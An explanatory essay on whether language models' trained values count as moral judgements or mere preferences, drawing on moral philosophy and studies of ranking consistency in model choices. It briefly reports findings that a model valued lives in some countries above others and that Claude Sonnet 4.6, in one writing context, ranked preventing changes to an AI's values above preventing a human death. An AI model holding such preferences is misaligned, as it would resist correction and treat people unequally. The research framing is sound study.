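# When an AI system's trained values count as moral and not merely as preferences

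## What separates a moral judgement from a preference

A moral judgement is a judgement that an act, a person or an institution is right or wrong in the way cruelty is wrong. A preference is a tendency to favour one option over another, and it does not bind anyone who does not share it. Most people can easily tell the two apart but would struggle to explain how. Philosophers argued about the distinguishing marks of moral judgement for most of the second half of the twentieth century without settling on any.

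The question now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training gives these models tendencies to favour some things over others. A typical model will explain how a vaccine works, decline to help poison a neighbour, and avoid swearing unless the user swears first. Developers and researchers call such tendencies the model's values, a term that covers both preferences about wording and opposition to murder. Whether any of a model's values are moral depends on what makes a judgement moral.

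Suppose Anna dislikes pistachio ice cream. Her dislike gives her a reason to order something else, but no reason to think that Ben is mistaken for loving it, or that she would become a worse person if she came to enjoy it.

Now suppose she remarks that a guest at her club has broken the dress code by coming to dinner without a tie. She is now claiming more than a preference. She is saying that a rule applies to him and that he broke it, even though he doesn't care about ties. But Hooker (2017) points out in *What makes a judgement a moral judgement* that club rules depend wholly on what the club decides, and that etiquette changes with popular opinion. If the committee drops the rule, guests who later come without a tie will not be breaking the dress code.

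Then Anna learns that a man down the road hurts people for fun, and she judges that what he does is wrong. His enjoyment does not excuse it, a committee could not make it right by voting for it, and he cannot opt out of the standard he has violated. Anna will also think that anger at him is appropriate, which she would not think about the guest. Hooker says we can criticise someone as foolish for wasting an afternoon or wearing colours that clash, but that hostile reactions such as resentment and indignation are out of place unless the person has failed morally.

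Strength of feeling does not distinguish a moral judgement from a preference. Anna may find pistachio revolting and feel only faint disapproval of a colleague's small lie, yet only the disapproval is moral. The type of act does not distinguish them either, since etiquette, law and morality often forbid the same thing. A guest who wears beach clothes to a funeral has broken a dress code. If he did it to humiliate the widow, he has also wronged her, and someone who objects only to his clothes has not yet judged that wrong.

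### "Moral" as opposed to what?

The word "moral" can be used to praise or to classify. A decision is moral in the first sense if it is decent or correct, and the opposite is "immoral". In the second sense, "moral" identifies a rule as belonging to morality, and the opposite is "non-moral". *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) takes this distinction from the philosopher William Frankena and shows how important it is. The philosophers who argued about the marks of moral judgement were using the second, descriptive sense. They wanted to distinguish moral rules from religious, aesthetic or prudential ones, regardless of whether the rules were good.

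In the descriptive sense, a cruel code can be a morality. Frankena proposed that a morality must deal with relations between people and must take account of how actions affect others from those others' own point of view, though "not necessarily all others". As Stich observes, this criterion admits "Nazi ethics", which asks each person to consider the effects of his actions on fellow Germans. It excludes pure egoism and, on some readings, Nietzsche. Anyone who wants to say that the Nazis had an evil morality, and not just odd tastes, needs the descriptive sense, even though people sometimes balk at calling a murderous code a morality. Hooker likewise counts as a moral theory one he finds immensely implausible, that people owe each other only what their society has actually agreed to, even if the agreement came about through coercion or lies.

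Someone can have a kind disposition without making any moral judgements. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a community of friendly, loving people who all want to live in peace and among whom violence is unheard of. Nobody there need ever have thought that violence is wrong, because their inhibition against hitting each other is different from the idea that hitting is forbidden.

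A language model could resemble that community. If training produced a model that never wrote a cruel sentence, its users would have good reason to be pleased, but its considerate behaviour would not settle whether it makes moral judgements or has moral values in this sense. A model that scolded its users for eating pork, told them they deserved to suffer for it and dismissed their reply that they saw nothing wrong with it would be unpleasant to deal with, but it might have the better claim to be moralizing.

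Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare at Oxford, tested definitions of moral judgement against ordinary usage. They rejected a definition if it classed as moral a judgement that competent speakers would never call moral. Frankena thought philosophers could also propose a better concept than the one in use, much as someone might define "scientific judgement" while rethinking what science should be. Stich mentions a 1957 study of the Navajo by John Ladd, who described a largely egoistic set of rules for conduct. Whether the Navajo as Ladd described them had a morality depends on the definition, and more fieldwork would not have settled it. Some questions about language models will probably turn out the same way. Ordinary usage developed around human beings and may leave some questions about machines unanswered.

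Hooker attributes to Dale Dorsey the more radical view that nobody can identify moral judgements before working out which moral theory is correct. Hooker grants that we need a moral theory to say what ultimately grounds a requirement, and a wider theory of reasons to say how much authority it has, but he denies that we need either to recognise a judgement as moral. That seems right, at least for clear cases, since a historian can identify the moral code of a society she abhors without deciding between Kant and Mill.

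### Joyce's seven features

Joyce needed a definition for a practical reason. His book asks whether natural selection gave human beings the capacity to make moral judgements, and he could not trace the origin of the capacity without saying what it was a capacity for. The second chapter closes with seven features:

1. Someone who makes a moral judgement expresses a belief and an attitude at once. "Mary took the book without paying" leaves it open whether the speaker minds; "Mary is a bad person" does not. Stich (2008), in *Some Questions About The Evolution of Morality*, reports one of Joyce's test sentences, in which a speaker declares that the Elgin Marbles morally ought to go back to Greece and adds that he subscribes to no moral standard in favour of returning them. Listeners would want to know what he was talking about. They would be just as puzzled if he said that keeping the marbles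 was wrong but that he did not believe it was wrong.

2. A moral judgement about what to do applies whatever the person's ends. "You ought to give up smoking" is ordinarily advice, and it loses its grip on a man who has no interest in his health. "You ought not to hit your brother" does not lose its grip on a boy who enjoys hitting him.

3. There is no opting out. A chess player who is tired of the rules can stop playing, and a club member can hand in his card. Nobody can hand in a card and thereby become free to torture.

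4. Moral requirements go beyond convention. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, and from that morning driving on the left was the offence. A parliament cannot do the same for cruelty. (Joyce leans here on psychologists' experiments with young children.)

5. Moral judgements chiefly govern relations between people, and they work in particular against individuals who pursue their own interests at everyone else's expense. A rule that hunters must share the kill is a central case. A private resolution to get up earlier is not.

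6. Moral judgements imply desert. To think that a man did wrong in cheating his business partner is to think that he has something coming to him, and that he would have it coming even if punishing him deterred nobody. A chess player who blunders away his queen may lose the game, but he has not earned a punishment.

7. Guilt helps to enforce them. A woman who lets down a friend, and knows that the friend will never find out, may still feel bad enough to make amends.

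In *The Evolution of Morality*, a review of Joyce's book of the same title, Singer (2006) notes that Joyce does not require every element to be present, because he thinks our conception of morality is somewhat indeterminate. The elements also differ in kind, since the requirement about belief and attitude concerns what a speaker expresses, whereas guilt helps regulate human behaviour. A creature that could not feel guilt would lack this means of regulation, but that alone would not show that it could not judge an act to be wrong.

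Joyce calls the special force of moral requirements "practical clout". It combines inescapability, meaning that a requirement applies to people whatever they happen to want, and authority, meaning that it gives them a real reason to act. He illustrates it with two cases that Behme describes and disputes in another review titled *The Evolution of Morality*. In one, Joyce eats like a pig in front of his own television. In the other, a man called Jack wants to murder John at the edge of an abandoned well on a lonely moor. Joyce expects readers to agree that his wish to eat messily outweighs the rules of etiquette, but that Jack's wish to kill does not outweigh the moral requirement against it. Behme replies that there is a simpler difference, which is that John gets hurt and nobody is there to suffer from the table manners. The objection is fair because the two cases differ in both respects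 at once, so they cannot show whether readers are responding to the special force of morality or to the presence of a victim. Using Joyce's features as tests would require varying them separately, which is at least easy to do with a language model.

None of this requires that moral judgements be true. Joyce concludes that nothing in the world could vindicate the authority they are supposed to have, and that we are not justified in endorsing any of them. He is describing what people take themselves to be saying when they call something wrong. So we can ask whether a model makes moral judgements without first deciding whether there are any moral facts.

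The most awkward objection to the list is that it may be too demanding for human beings. Joyce holds that people in every known society make moral judgements, and he cites the precepts in the Egyptian Book of the Dead and the epic of Gilgamesh as part of his evidence. Stich replies in the 2008 paper that we know almost nothing about the linguistic conventions of the people who produced those texts, so we cannot say whether their precepts expressed the combination of belief and attitude that Joyce requires. He suspects that moral judgement as Joyce defines it is a fairly recent habit of Western and Western-influenced cultures, and he asks Joyce for evidence to the contrary. If Stich is even partly right, a language model that lacked one of the seven features might share that lack with many people whom nobody would describe as having no morality. Any test built on the list therefore needs a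 human comparison group, preferably one that includes people other than American undergraduates.

### Hare's three marks

Joyce's list of seven features omits impartiality, so a moral code could have all seven and still count some people's interests for more than others'. Singer finds it conspicuous that the list also omits universalizability, the closely related requirement that a judgement about one case extend to every case with the same relevant features. Universalizability was central to the most influential earlier account, which Hare set out in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and developed over the following decades. Hare eventually characterized moral judgements as prescriptive, universalizable and overriding.

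Hare meant by "prescriptive" that the judgement entails an imperative. If I accept that one ought to return lost wallets, I am committed to "let me return this wallet", and accepting that commits me to returning it when the occasion arises. He defined "universalizable" as a restriction on vocabulary. A moral rule may contain general descriptions but no proper names, so a rule about Anna would not qualify, but a rule about people with four left-handed grandparents would, however few there are. A rule can meet this condition and still be partial, as "everyone should put their own children first" does. A judgement is overriding if it takes precedence whenever it conflicts with considerations of another kind. Someone who agrees that a joke would be cruel but tells it because it is funny has not treated the cruelty as overriding. Stich cites Frankena and Paul Taylor for this condition, which Hare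 also adopted in his later work.

The two lists can classify the same speaker differently. A man might say, apparently in earnest, that lying is wrong, yet lie whenever it suits him and feel no discomfort. On Hare's account he does not really accept the judgement, because accepting it would have committed him to acting on it. On Joyce's account his utterance still expresses disapproval of lying, because that is what the words express by convention, much as "I apologise" expresses regret whether or not the speaker feels any. A language model could easily be a case of this sort. It produces fluent moral sentences on request, but people have to find out separately how it behaves when it has a task to finish.

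Neither list can serve as the agreed standard. Stich concludes that none of these formal conditions came close to consensus during the three decades when philosophers debated them most actively. Each condition therefore needs its own supporting argument.

### How a language model comes to have values

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when the developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of human writing. The training procedure strengthens the numerical connections that produce accurate predictions and weakens those that produce poor ones. Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that these connections gradually come to encode the statistical regularities of the text. Those include regularities in how people praise, blame, excuse and forbid. By the end of pretraining, a model can convincingly continue a sermon,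 a court judgment or a racist pamphlet.

Further training narrows this down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of that sort more likely. Heylighen notes that this would be far too slow a way to teach a model facts or grammar, because it would take too many human verdicts, and that it works because the model has already learned them in pretraining. Human verdicts are expensive, so developers also have another AI system compare answers. Either kind of rater can work from written principles, such as that admitting uncertainty is better than bluffing. Some developers also train the model on a long document that sets out their principles. Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

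This training procedure does not distinguish moral values from other preferences. A rater who prefers the shorter of two answers and a rater who prefers the one that does not help a stalker record their choices in the same way, and those choices change the network through the same calculation. If a model does treat some of its values as moral and others as matters of style, it must have learned the difference from the content of its training, either from how differently people write about cruelty and punctuation or from principles that state the difference explicitly. It could have learned this, since so much human writing is about right and wrong, but the success of the training is not evidence that it did.

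The usual measurements do not directly reveal the difference between a moral judgement and a preference. A value profile is the pattern of what a model favours and disfavours across many cases, as shown by its statements, choices and actions. Researchers measure it in three ways. They can give the model a questionnaire, asking for instance how strongly it agrees that people should obey the law. They can make the model choose between two outcomes and repeat this for hundreds of pairs. Or they can give the model a task in which it could gain by cheating, and watch what it does.

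The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns forced choices into scores. It gives each outcome A a positive score *s*(A) and assumes that the chance of A being picked over B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). If an AI model picks A in 80 out of 100 comparisons with B, then A's score is four times B's. With enough pairs, every outcome can be placed on one scale. The scores measure how reliably the AI model favours one outcome over another, which for many purposes is what a developer wants to know, but they don't distinguish between different ways of favouring an outcome. If Anna were given pairs drawn from a set containing both flavours of ice cream and acts of cruelty, the procedure would score them all in the same units.

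### Could values simply be systematic preferences?

One response is that values are nothing more than preferences. Heylighen notes that people commonly use "values" to mean moral values, but defines the word more broadly as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. A few values are absolute, such as the prohibition on abusing one's children. Most are relative, such as a preference for sustainable products, which a shopper must weigh against price, safety, looks and other factors. By this definition, language models clearly have values, which Heylighen calls "acquired preferences", absorbed from human writing and feedback.

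The definition fits what the measurements measure, and it lets people discuss a model's values without taking a position on whether the model is conscious. It also suits Heylighen's purpose, which is to explain why nobody can write human values down as a simple formula for a machine to maximise, not to say what makes a value moral.

But the definition alone does not capture the difference between Anna's three cases. She favours vanilla over pistachio, ties over bare collars and kindness over cruelty, and she may do all of it with perfect consistency. The distinction between absolute and relative values does not capture the difference either. A man who would never eat liquorice has an absolute preference, but he does not think that people who eat it are doing wrong. Many moral considerations, on the other hand, are relative. For example, most people think a promise matters and that a medical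 emergency matters more.

A deflationist can do better by making the preferences more elaborate, but this still leaves out the idea that the neighbour is at fault. Perhaps Anna prefers that nobody be cruel, including people who would enjoy it, people whose government allows it, and herself if she ever loses her present scruples. This preference would produce the same choices as a moral judgement in hundreds of forced comparisons, and it partly captures why the neighbour's enjoyment is no defence. But a snob might similarly prefer that nobody wear brown shoes with a blue suit, whatever they want and whatever the fashion, and might want this to hold even if his own taste declined. He can still recognise that a man who wears them has done nothing to answer for. If he thinks the man does have something to answer for, he has added to his preference the very thought that needs explaining.

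Heylighen argues that human values differ from a model's preferences because living things must keep themselves going or die. This need, he says, gives their values a persistence and a "normative force" that a model's acquired preferences lack. It might explain why organisms care about anything, but it cannot explain what makes some of their values moral, because he traces the same kind of value down to a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison, and even to a cell membrane that admits nutrients and keeps out toxins. A bacterium has as much at stake in its own survival as a person does, but it does not make moral judgements, such as blaming others.

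## Whether a model has stable values to classify

The marks that Joyce and Hare proposed apply to judgements that somebody holds. We need to know that a model disapproves of cruelty fairly consistently before we ask whether its disapproval is moral or a matter of taste. If it treats cruelty as worse than rudeness on one occasion and better on the next, for no reason anyone can find, it has neither a moral judgement nor a preference about the two to classify.

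To form a ranking, a set of choices must at least be transitive. Someone who judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, must also judge A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate a failure of transitivity with an AI system that helps choose military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The system judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, but C worse than A.

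Suppose a system judges that striking target A would be worse than striking B, striking B worse than striking C, and striking C worse than striking A. It might give a sensible explanation for each verdict, but it cannot have reached them by comparing how wrong each strike would be on a single scale. The first two verdicts would place A above C on that scale, and the third would place C above A. An officer who used the system to rule out targets two at a time could end up with any of the three, depending on which pair came up first.

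The usual scoring methods can hide cycles in a system's choices. Bradley–Terry, which turns forced choices into scores, returns scores even when the choices are cyclic. If the system picks A over B as the worse target in 80% of trials, B over C in 80% and C over A in 80%, the best-fitting scores are three equal numbers, which predict an even split on every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think the system had no opinion, though it has a strong one about each pair. Researchers therefore have to look for cycles directly or check how well the scores predict choices.

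### Seven moral principles in pairs

Wasson and colleagues looked for cycles in five models, which they queried between January and April 2026. They took seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The principles were authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings and care for physical well-being. Each principle had a set of one-sentence stories in which somebody violates it. For example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, or an American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. The researchers gave the model two stories at a time and required it to answer "1" or "2" for the one that was morally worse.

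Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of stories, ordered from most to least severe by human ratings, and showed every pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers could read the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the model wrote anything, without asking the same question repeatedly.

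They then compared these probabilities with three accounts of how rankings might produce them. On the weak account, the model has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. On the decisive account, it follows its one ranking at least nine times in ten. On the mixture account, it has several rankings and draws one for each answer.

A mixture of orderly rankings can look disorderly. Suppose a model draws equally often on the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each listed from worst to best. It will judge A worse than B two times in three, B worse than C two times in three, and C worse than A two times in three. But no mixture can explain a model that always judges A worse than B and B worse than C yet is evenly split between A and C, because A would have to be worse than C in every ranking it draws on. Wasson and colleagues used a computer to check whether any weighting of the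 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles would reproduce each set of probabilities.

| Model | Sets fitting one ranking weakly | Sets fitting one ranking decisively | Sets fitting a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
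| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models have only partial and unstable moral orderings, but this weak result is better than it looks. The test is strict, because a single cycle among the 35 possible triples of principles fails the whole set. Only about one in 400 of the roughly two million ways to settle the 21 pairs of principles is free of cycles, so a model that chose at random would almost never pass. The full results list 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or just under 2%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

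The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. Some changes were small, such as two neighbouring principles trading places, but others were drastic. With one order, Grok ranked a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel as the worst offender in the fourth block, followed by a morgue worker who eats pizza off a corpse. With the other order, those two came last, and the worst offender was a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other models for none.

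A habit of favouring one position can even help a model pass. If a model always answers "1", and the researchers draw pairs from a list and always show the earlier item first, its answers will form a flawless and decisive ranking that copies the list. Reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Passing in one order is therefore weak evidence of a ranking unless the model also passes in the other order with the same ranking.

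GPT-5.2 decisively fitted a single ranking in half its sets, while the other four models did so in two sets out of 48. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are built for speed and low cost, so the gap may reflect capability, but five models are too few to tell.

The method reads the first token of each answer, so all five models had to answer with reasoning switched off. Reasoning is the step in which a model writes out its working before it answers, and models that do this sometimes reach different conclusions. The method also excluded Claude, because Anthropic does not provide the token probabilities. Within a block, the human raters' severity scores differed by up to about a point on a five-point scale, so a ranking of the stories is not necessarily a ranking of the principles behind them.

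### Fitting utilities to choices

A year and a half earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had concluded much more confidently in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent value systems and that coherence grows with scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and pooled the answers.

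They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry. It treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ, as if the AI model drew a fresh value from the curve every time it considered the outcome. The chance that it picks *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and spreads of one unit each, the AI model should pick the better one about 76% of the time. Shrink both spreads to a fifth of a unit and it should pick the better one almost every time. A computer searches for the means and spreads that best match some of the choices, and the researchers check how well these predict choices they held back.

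The predictions improved as models grew more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from larger models' internal activity, so the utilities are less likely to be a by-product of the fitting. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or buried the question in a long software log. GPT-4o's utilities also implied that it valued lives in some countries above lives in others.

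### Could averaging account for the difference?

Wasson and colleagues show that averaging can make a model look more orderly than it is. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people in an earlier human study did. Gemini failed the mixture test on every individual set but passed it on its averages. Part of the reason is that the average of several mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can create this kind of order but cannot destroy it.

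They overstate slightly when they write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, because GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one they list for its fourth block, in both orders. Averaging also does not always make the rankings more consistent. Llama 4's averages contained 11 cyclic triples, more than any of its individual sets.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged less, pooling repeated answers to the same question with its options in both orders, but not answers to different stories. They argue that pooling the two orders is justified because a model forced to choose when it has no preference may answer "A" whichever option is listed first. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

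That is good evidence of indifference between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues also point out that utilities fit much better after averaging, but this shows less than they suggest, because averaging cancels any consistent tendency to choose "A", whether it reflects indifference or only habit. Even if Grok's reversal meant that it was indifferent about which offence was worse, it would still have had no ranking of those offences to classify.

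Averaging probably explains some of the disagreement between the two studies, but they also report different quantities. If 1% of a model's triples formed cycles, independently of one another, about 30% of its sets of seven items would still contain at least one cycle, so the same model could look consistent by one measure and inconsistent by the other. The options differed too. A model is unlikely to form a cycle among options as different as a kayak, a cure for a disease and an asteroid strike, whereas Wasson and colleagues grouped offences of roughly similar severity, where cycles are most likely. They have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so someone could average only the two orders within each block and see how much of the inconsistency remains.

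Some inconsistency in a model's choices would probably remain even if wording and order were held fixed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports tests of seven open-weight models, partly on dilemmas about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. With wording and order fixed, the choices were still less consistent than a single ranking with random noise would allow. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

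The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues used often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. This seems to conflict with the 13 sets out of 60 in Wasson and colleagues' test, but the mixture in that test had to reproduce every probability almost exactly. Chawla and colleagues' mixture only had to predict better than a single ranking, which it could do even if it got some probabilities wrong.

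Inconsistent answers also don't necessarily mean that a model lacks a view. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistency when they asked which of two American cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers fitted a mixture of rankings, where the main one placed Denver forty-first and some others placed it third. This looks like confusion about Denver, and a model could be similarly confused about a moral case.

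### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues' basic finding has held up on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility fitting on seven recent models, again pooling both orders and with reasoning off. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Saving more members of the same group almost always scored higher than saving fewer. Prediction accuracy was lowest for political policies, averaging 92.1%, where the options have no quantities to compare.

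Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder task. They took outcomes from the original list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing whatever made the outcome worth choosing. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often as the outcome improves. GPT-5.4 without reasoning met this standard in only 41.3% of comparisons, and reasoning raised the figure to 58.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, with 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it, which counts against a simple link between scale and coherence.

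This measure is also strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. But the researchers had pooled both orders, so averaging over them does not by itself guarantee coherent results.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably stop a model from favouring an option because of its position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with eight or nine billion parameters and reports that explaining before answering made this bias several times stronger in three of them and reversed it in the fourth. These models are much weaker than GPT-5.4, so this finding is compatible with the GPT-5.4 result.

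The task a model is working on affects how it ranks outcomes more than small changes of wording do. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models reason before choosing between outcomes, sometimes with no context and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur, but it did so for none of them when given no context. In a companion experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question significantly changed the model's rankings of countries in 10% of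 comparisons, and changing the writing task did so in 37%.

These shifts could mean that the model's own ranking changed, or that a model drafting a script in a user's voice was guessing what that user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Anyone classifying a model's values would have to, because a guess about someone else's opinion is neither a moral judgement nor a preference of the model's.

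Coherence also varies with the subject. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs about AI systems themselves, such as accepting deletion or a loss of computing power. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

So at least the more capable models have something to classify, but the classification has to be coarse. Their choices are stable when the options are far apart and much less so when they are close. That may be enough for most of the criteria. Anna can be sure that it is wrong to run over a squirrel on purpose, and wrong to eat off a corpse, without a settled view about which is worse. If her ranking changed from day to day, we would not conclude that she had no moral opinions about either. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that the order of presentation sways human moral judgements too,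 and they leave open whether it sways models more.

### Coherent tastes

A stable ranking would show only that a model meets a precondition for weighing moral values. Wasson and colleagues argue that a model whose choices can be ranked may still lack moral competence, because it may have produced those choices by a process with no moral content. Moral competence requires responding to the morally relevant considerations.

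Language models can have consistent tastes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them do the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues. The models generally chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was dull, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. They preferred explaining a concept to giving relationship advice, and they tended to avoid work from the real-estate industry. Avoiding that work doesn't imply that they think real estate is wrong. A model could rank acts of cruelty just as consistently and still treat cruelty the way these models treat alphabetising, as something to avoid when there is a choice.

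## Inescapability: requirements that apply whatever one wants

Moral requirements, unlike advice about ice cream, apply to people whatever they want. Immanuel Kant drew the classic version of this contrast in the eighteenth century, using "imperative" for any statement that someone ought to do something. A hypothetical imperative applies to people only if they have a certain goal, such as getting home by six. A categorical imperative applies to them whatever their goals are, a feature Joyce calls inescapability.

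According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant thought that a hypothetical imperative applies only to people who have committed themselves to an end, not to those who merely want it. "If you want pastrami, try the corner deli" would therefore not strictly count. Later writers mostly ignore this condition and include advice based on any desire or interest.

A requirement can apply to everybody without being inescapable. Kant believed that all human beings necessarily will their own happiness. If saving for old age were a sure means to happiness, everyone ought to save, but only because everyone shares that end. To find out whether a requirement is inescapable, we have to ask whether it would still apply to someone who lacked the end, even if no such person exists. A language model's advice to every user to brush their teeth may depend on the assumption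 that every user wants to keep their teeth.

### Foot's comparison with etiquette

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), accepted that moral judgements are inescapable in this sense but denied that this makes them special. In her example, someone tells a traveller that he should take a certain train, believing that he is going home. If he is going somewhere else, the adviser has to withdraw the advice. But a man who owes money to a friend cannot refute the moral claim that he ought to repay it by showing that repayment would not benefit him.

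Foot then points out that etiquette, like morality, applies to people whatever they want. The etiquette of her day required a third-person answer to a third-person invitation, even from people who thought the rule was nonsense. A club secretary might tell a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room. If the member answers that he is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him, the secretary will not take back the instruction.

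The rule about invitations still applies to someone who has lost the relevant desire, but Kant's followers would not accept that it is a categorical imperative. They therefore have to say what else makes a requirement moral. They usually answer that moral requirements also give everyone a reason to comply, but that is a claim about authority rather than inescapability.

Foot also considers whether morality might be inescapable in some stronger way, since people say that they "have to" do what is right. In ordinary uses of the phrase, a man has to go along if strong men are dragging him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job. None of these uses fits, since moral requirements are supposed to hold without compulsion, penalties or prior acceptance. Foot suspects that all that remains is a feeling produced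 by strict moral teaching. Someone can likewise feel as if he is falling without moving downwards, and nobody concludes that he must be falling in some special sense.

Foot concludes that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than rules of etiquette do. Someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) warns against taking this to mean that morality is merely conventional. Foot thought that facts about human life fix much of what morality requires, and she compared it with etiquette only in how the two bear on people who don't care about them. She later gave up her view about reasons, but her observation about the club secretary does not depend on it.

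The lack of an exit, the third feature on Joyce's list, may distinguish morality from clubs, but it is not enough to make a rule moral. *Morality without Categoricity* (Ventham, 2023) quotes Joyce's example of Celadus, an unwilling gladiator who cannot leave. The rules of combat, which are not moral rules, forbid him to throw sand in an opponent's eyes. A Roman spectator who approves of those rules will not take back "Celadus ought not to throw sand" on learning that Celadus wants to throw it and that it is his best way of getting what he wants. Joyce calls requirements of this sort weakly categorical, and reserves "strongly categorical" for those that also have a special force as reasons.

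So inescapability separates requirements from preferences, but it doesn't separate morality from table manners or the rules of the arena. This makes it a more informative test when a language model fails it. If a model stopped objecting to cruelty on learning that the cruel person enjoyed it, its objection would have been a preference or advice. A model that kept objecting might still be treating cruelty as a breach of etiquette.

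Some philosophers would reject even this. Ventham argues that moral obligations apply only to people with moral desires, such as a desire to help others. She thinks an objective moral standard can still exist, much as a country's laws exist independently of the foreigners they don't apply to. Someone with no moral desires could therefore fall short of the standard without having any obligation to meet it. Few philosophers agree, and she presents the view as a departure from what most assume. But someone who holds it can still make moral judgements, so it would be a mistake to fail a model for answering as she does. A test can allow for this by asking only whether an act is wrong, not whether the agent has an obligation or a reason not to do it.

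### Why moral demands seem to come from outside

Foot attributed the feeling of inescapability to how people are taught morality. The philosopher Kyle Stanford offered an evolutionary explanation in *The Difference Between Ice Cream and Nazis* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2018). People experience a liking for ice cream as a fact about themselves, but they experience the demand not to act like a Nazi as imposed from outside on them and everyone else. Stanford calls this externalization and finds it puzzling. Natural selection gets animals to eat and care for their young by making them want to, and it could apparently have made humans cooperative in the same way, by giving them a strong taste for sharing and keeping promises.

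He answers that a mere taste for sharing would leave people open to exploitation. A hunter who simply enjoys sharing meat has no particular objection to companions who don't enjoy it, so he keeps sharing with people who give nothing back. If he instead feels that sharing is demanded of everyone, that feeling leads him both to share and to avoid those who won't, and he ends up among other sharers. Whenever a group adopts a new norm, its members likewise start both to follow it and to judge possible partners by it, without having to evolve a separate safeguard each time.

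Davis and Kelly (2018), in *Norms, not moral norms*, endorse Stanford's interest in the mixture of objective and subjective elements in human norms. But they object that externalization conflates two separate properties, neither of which can mark a norm as moral. They would rather study norms in general, and they state in their subtitle that the boundaries of morality do not matter.

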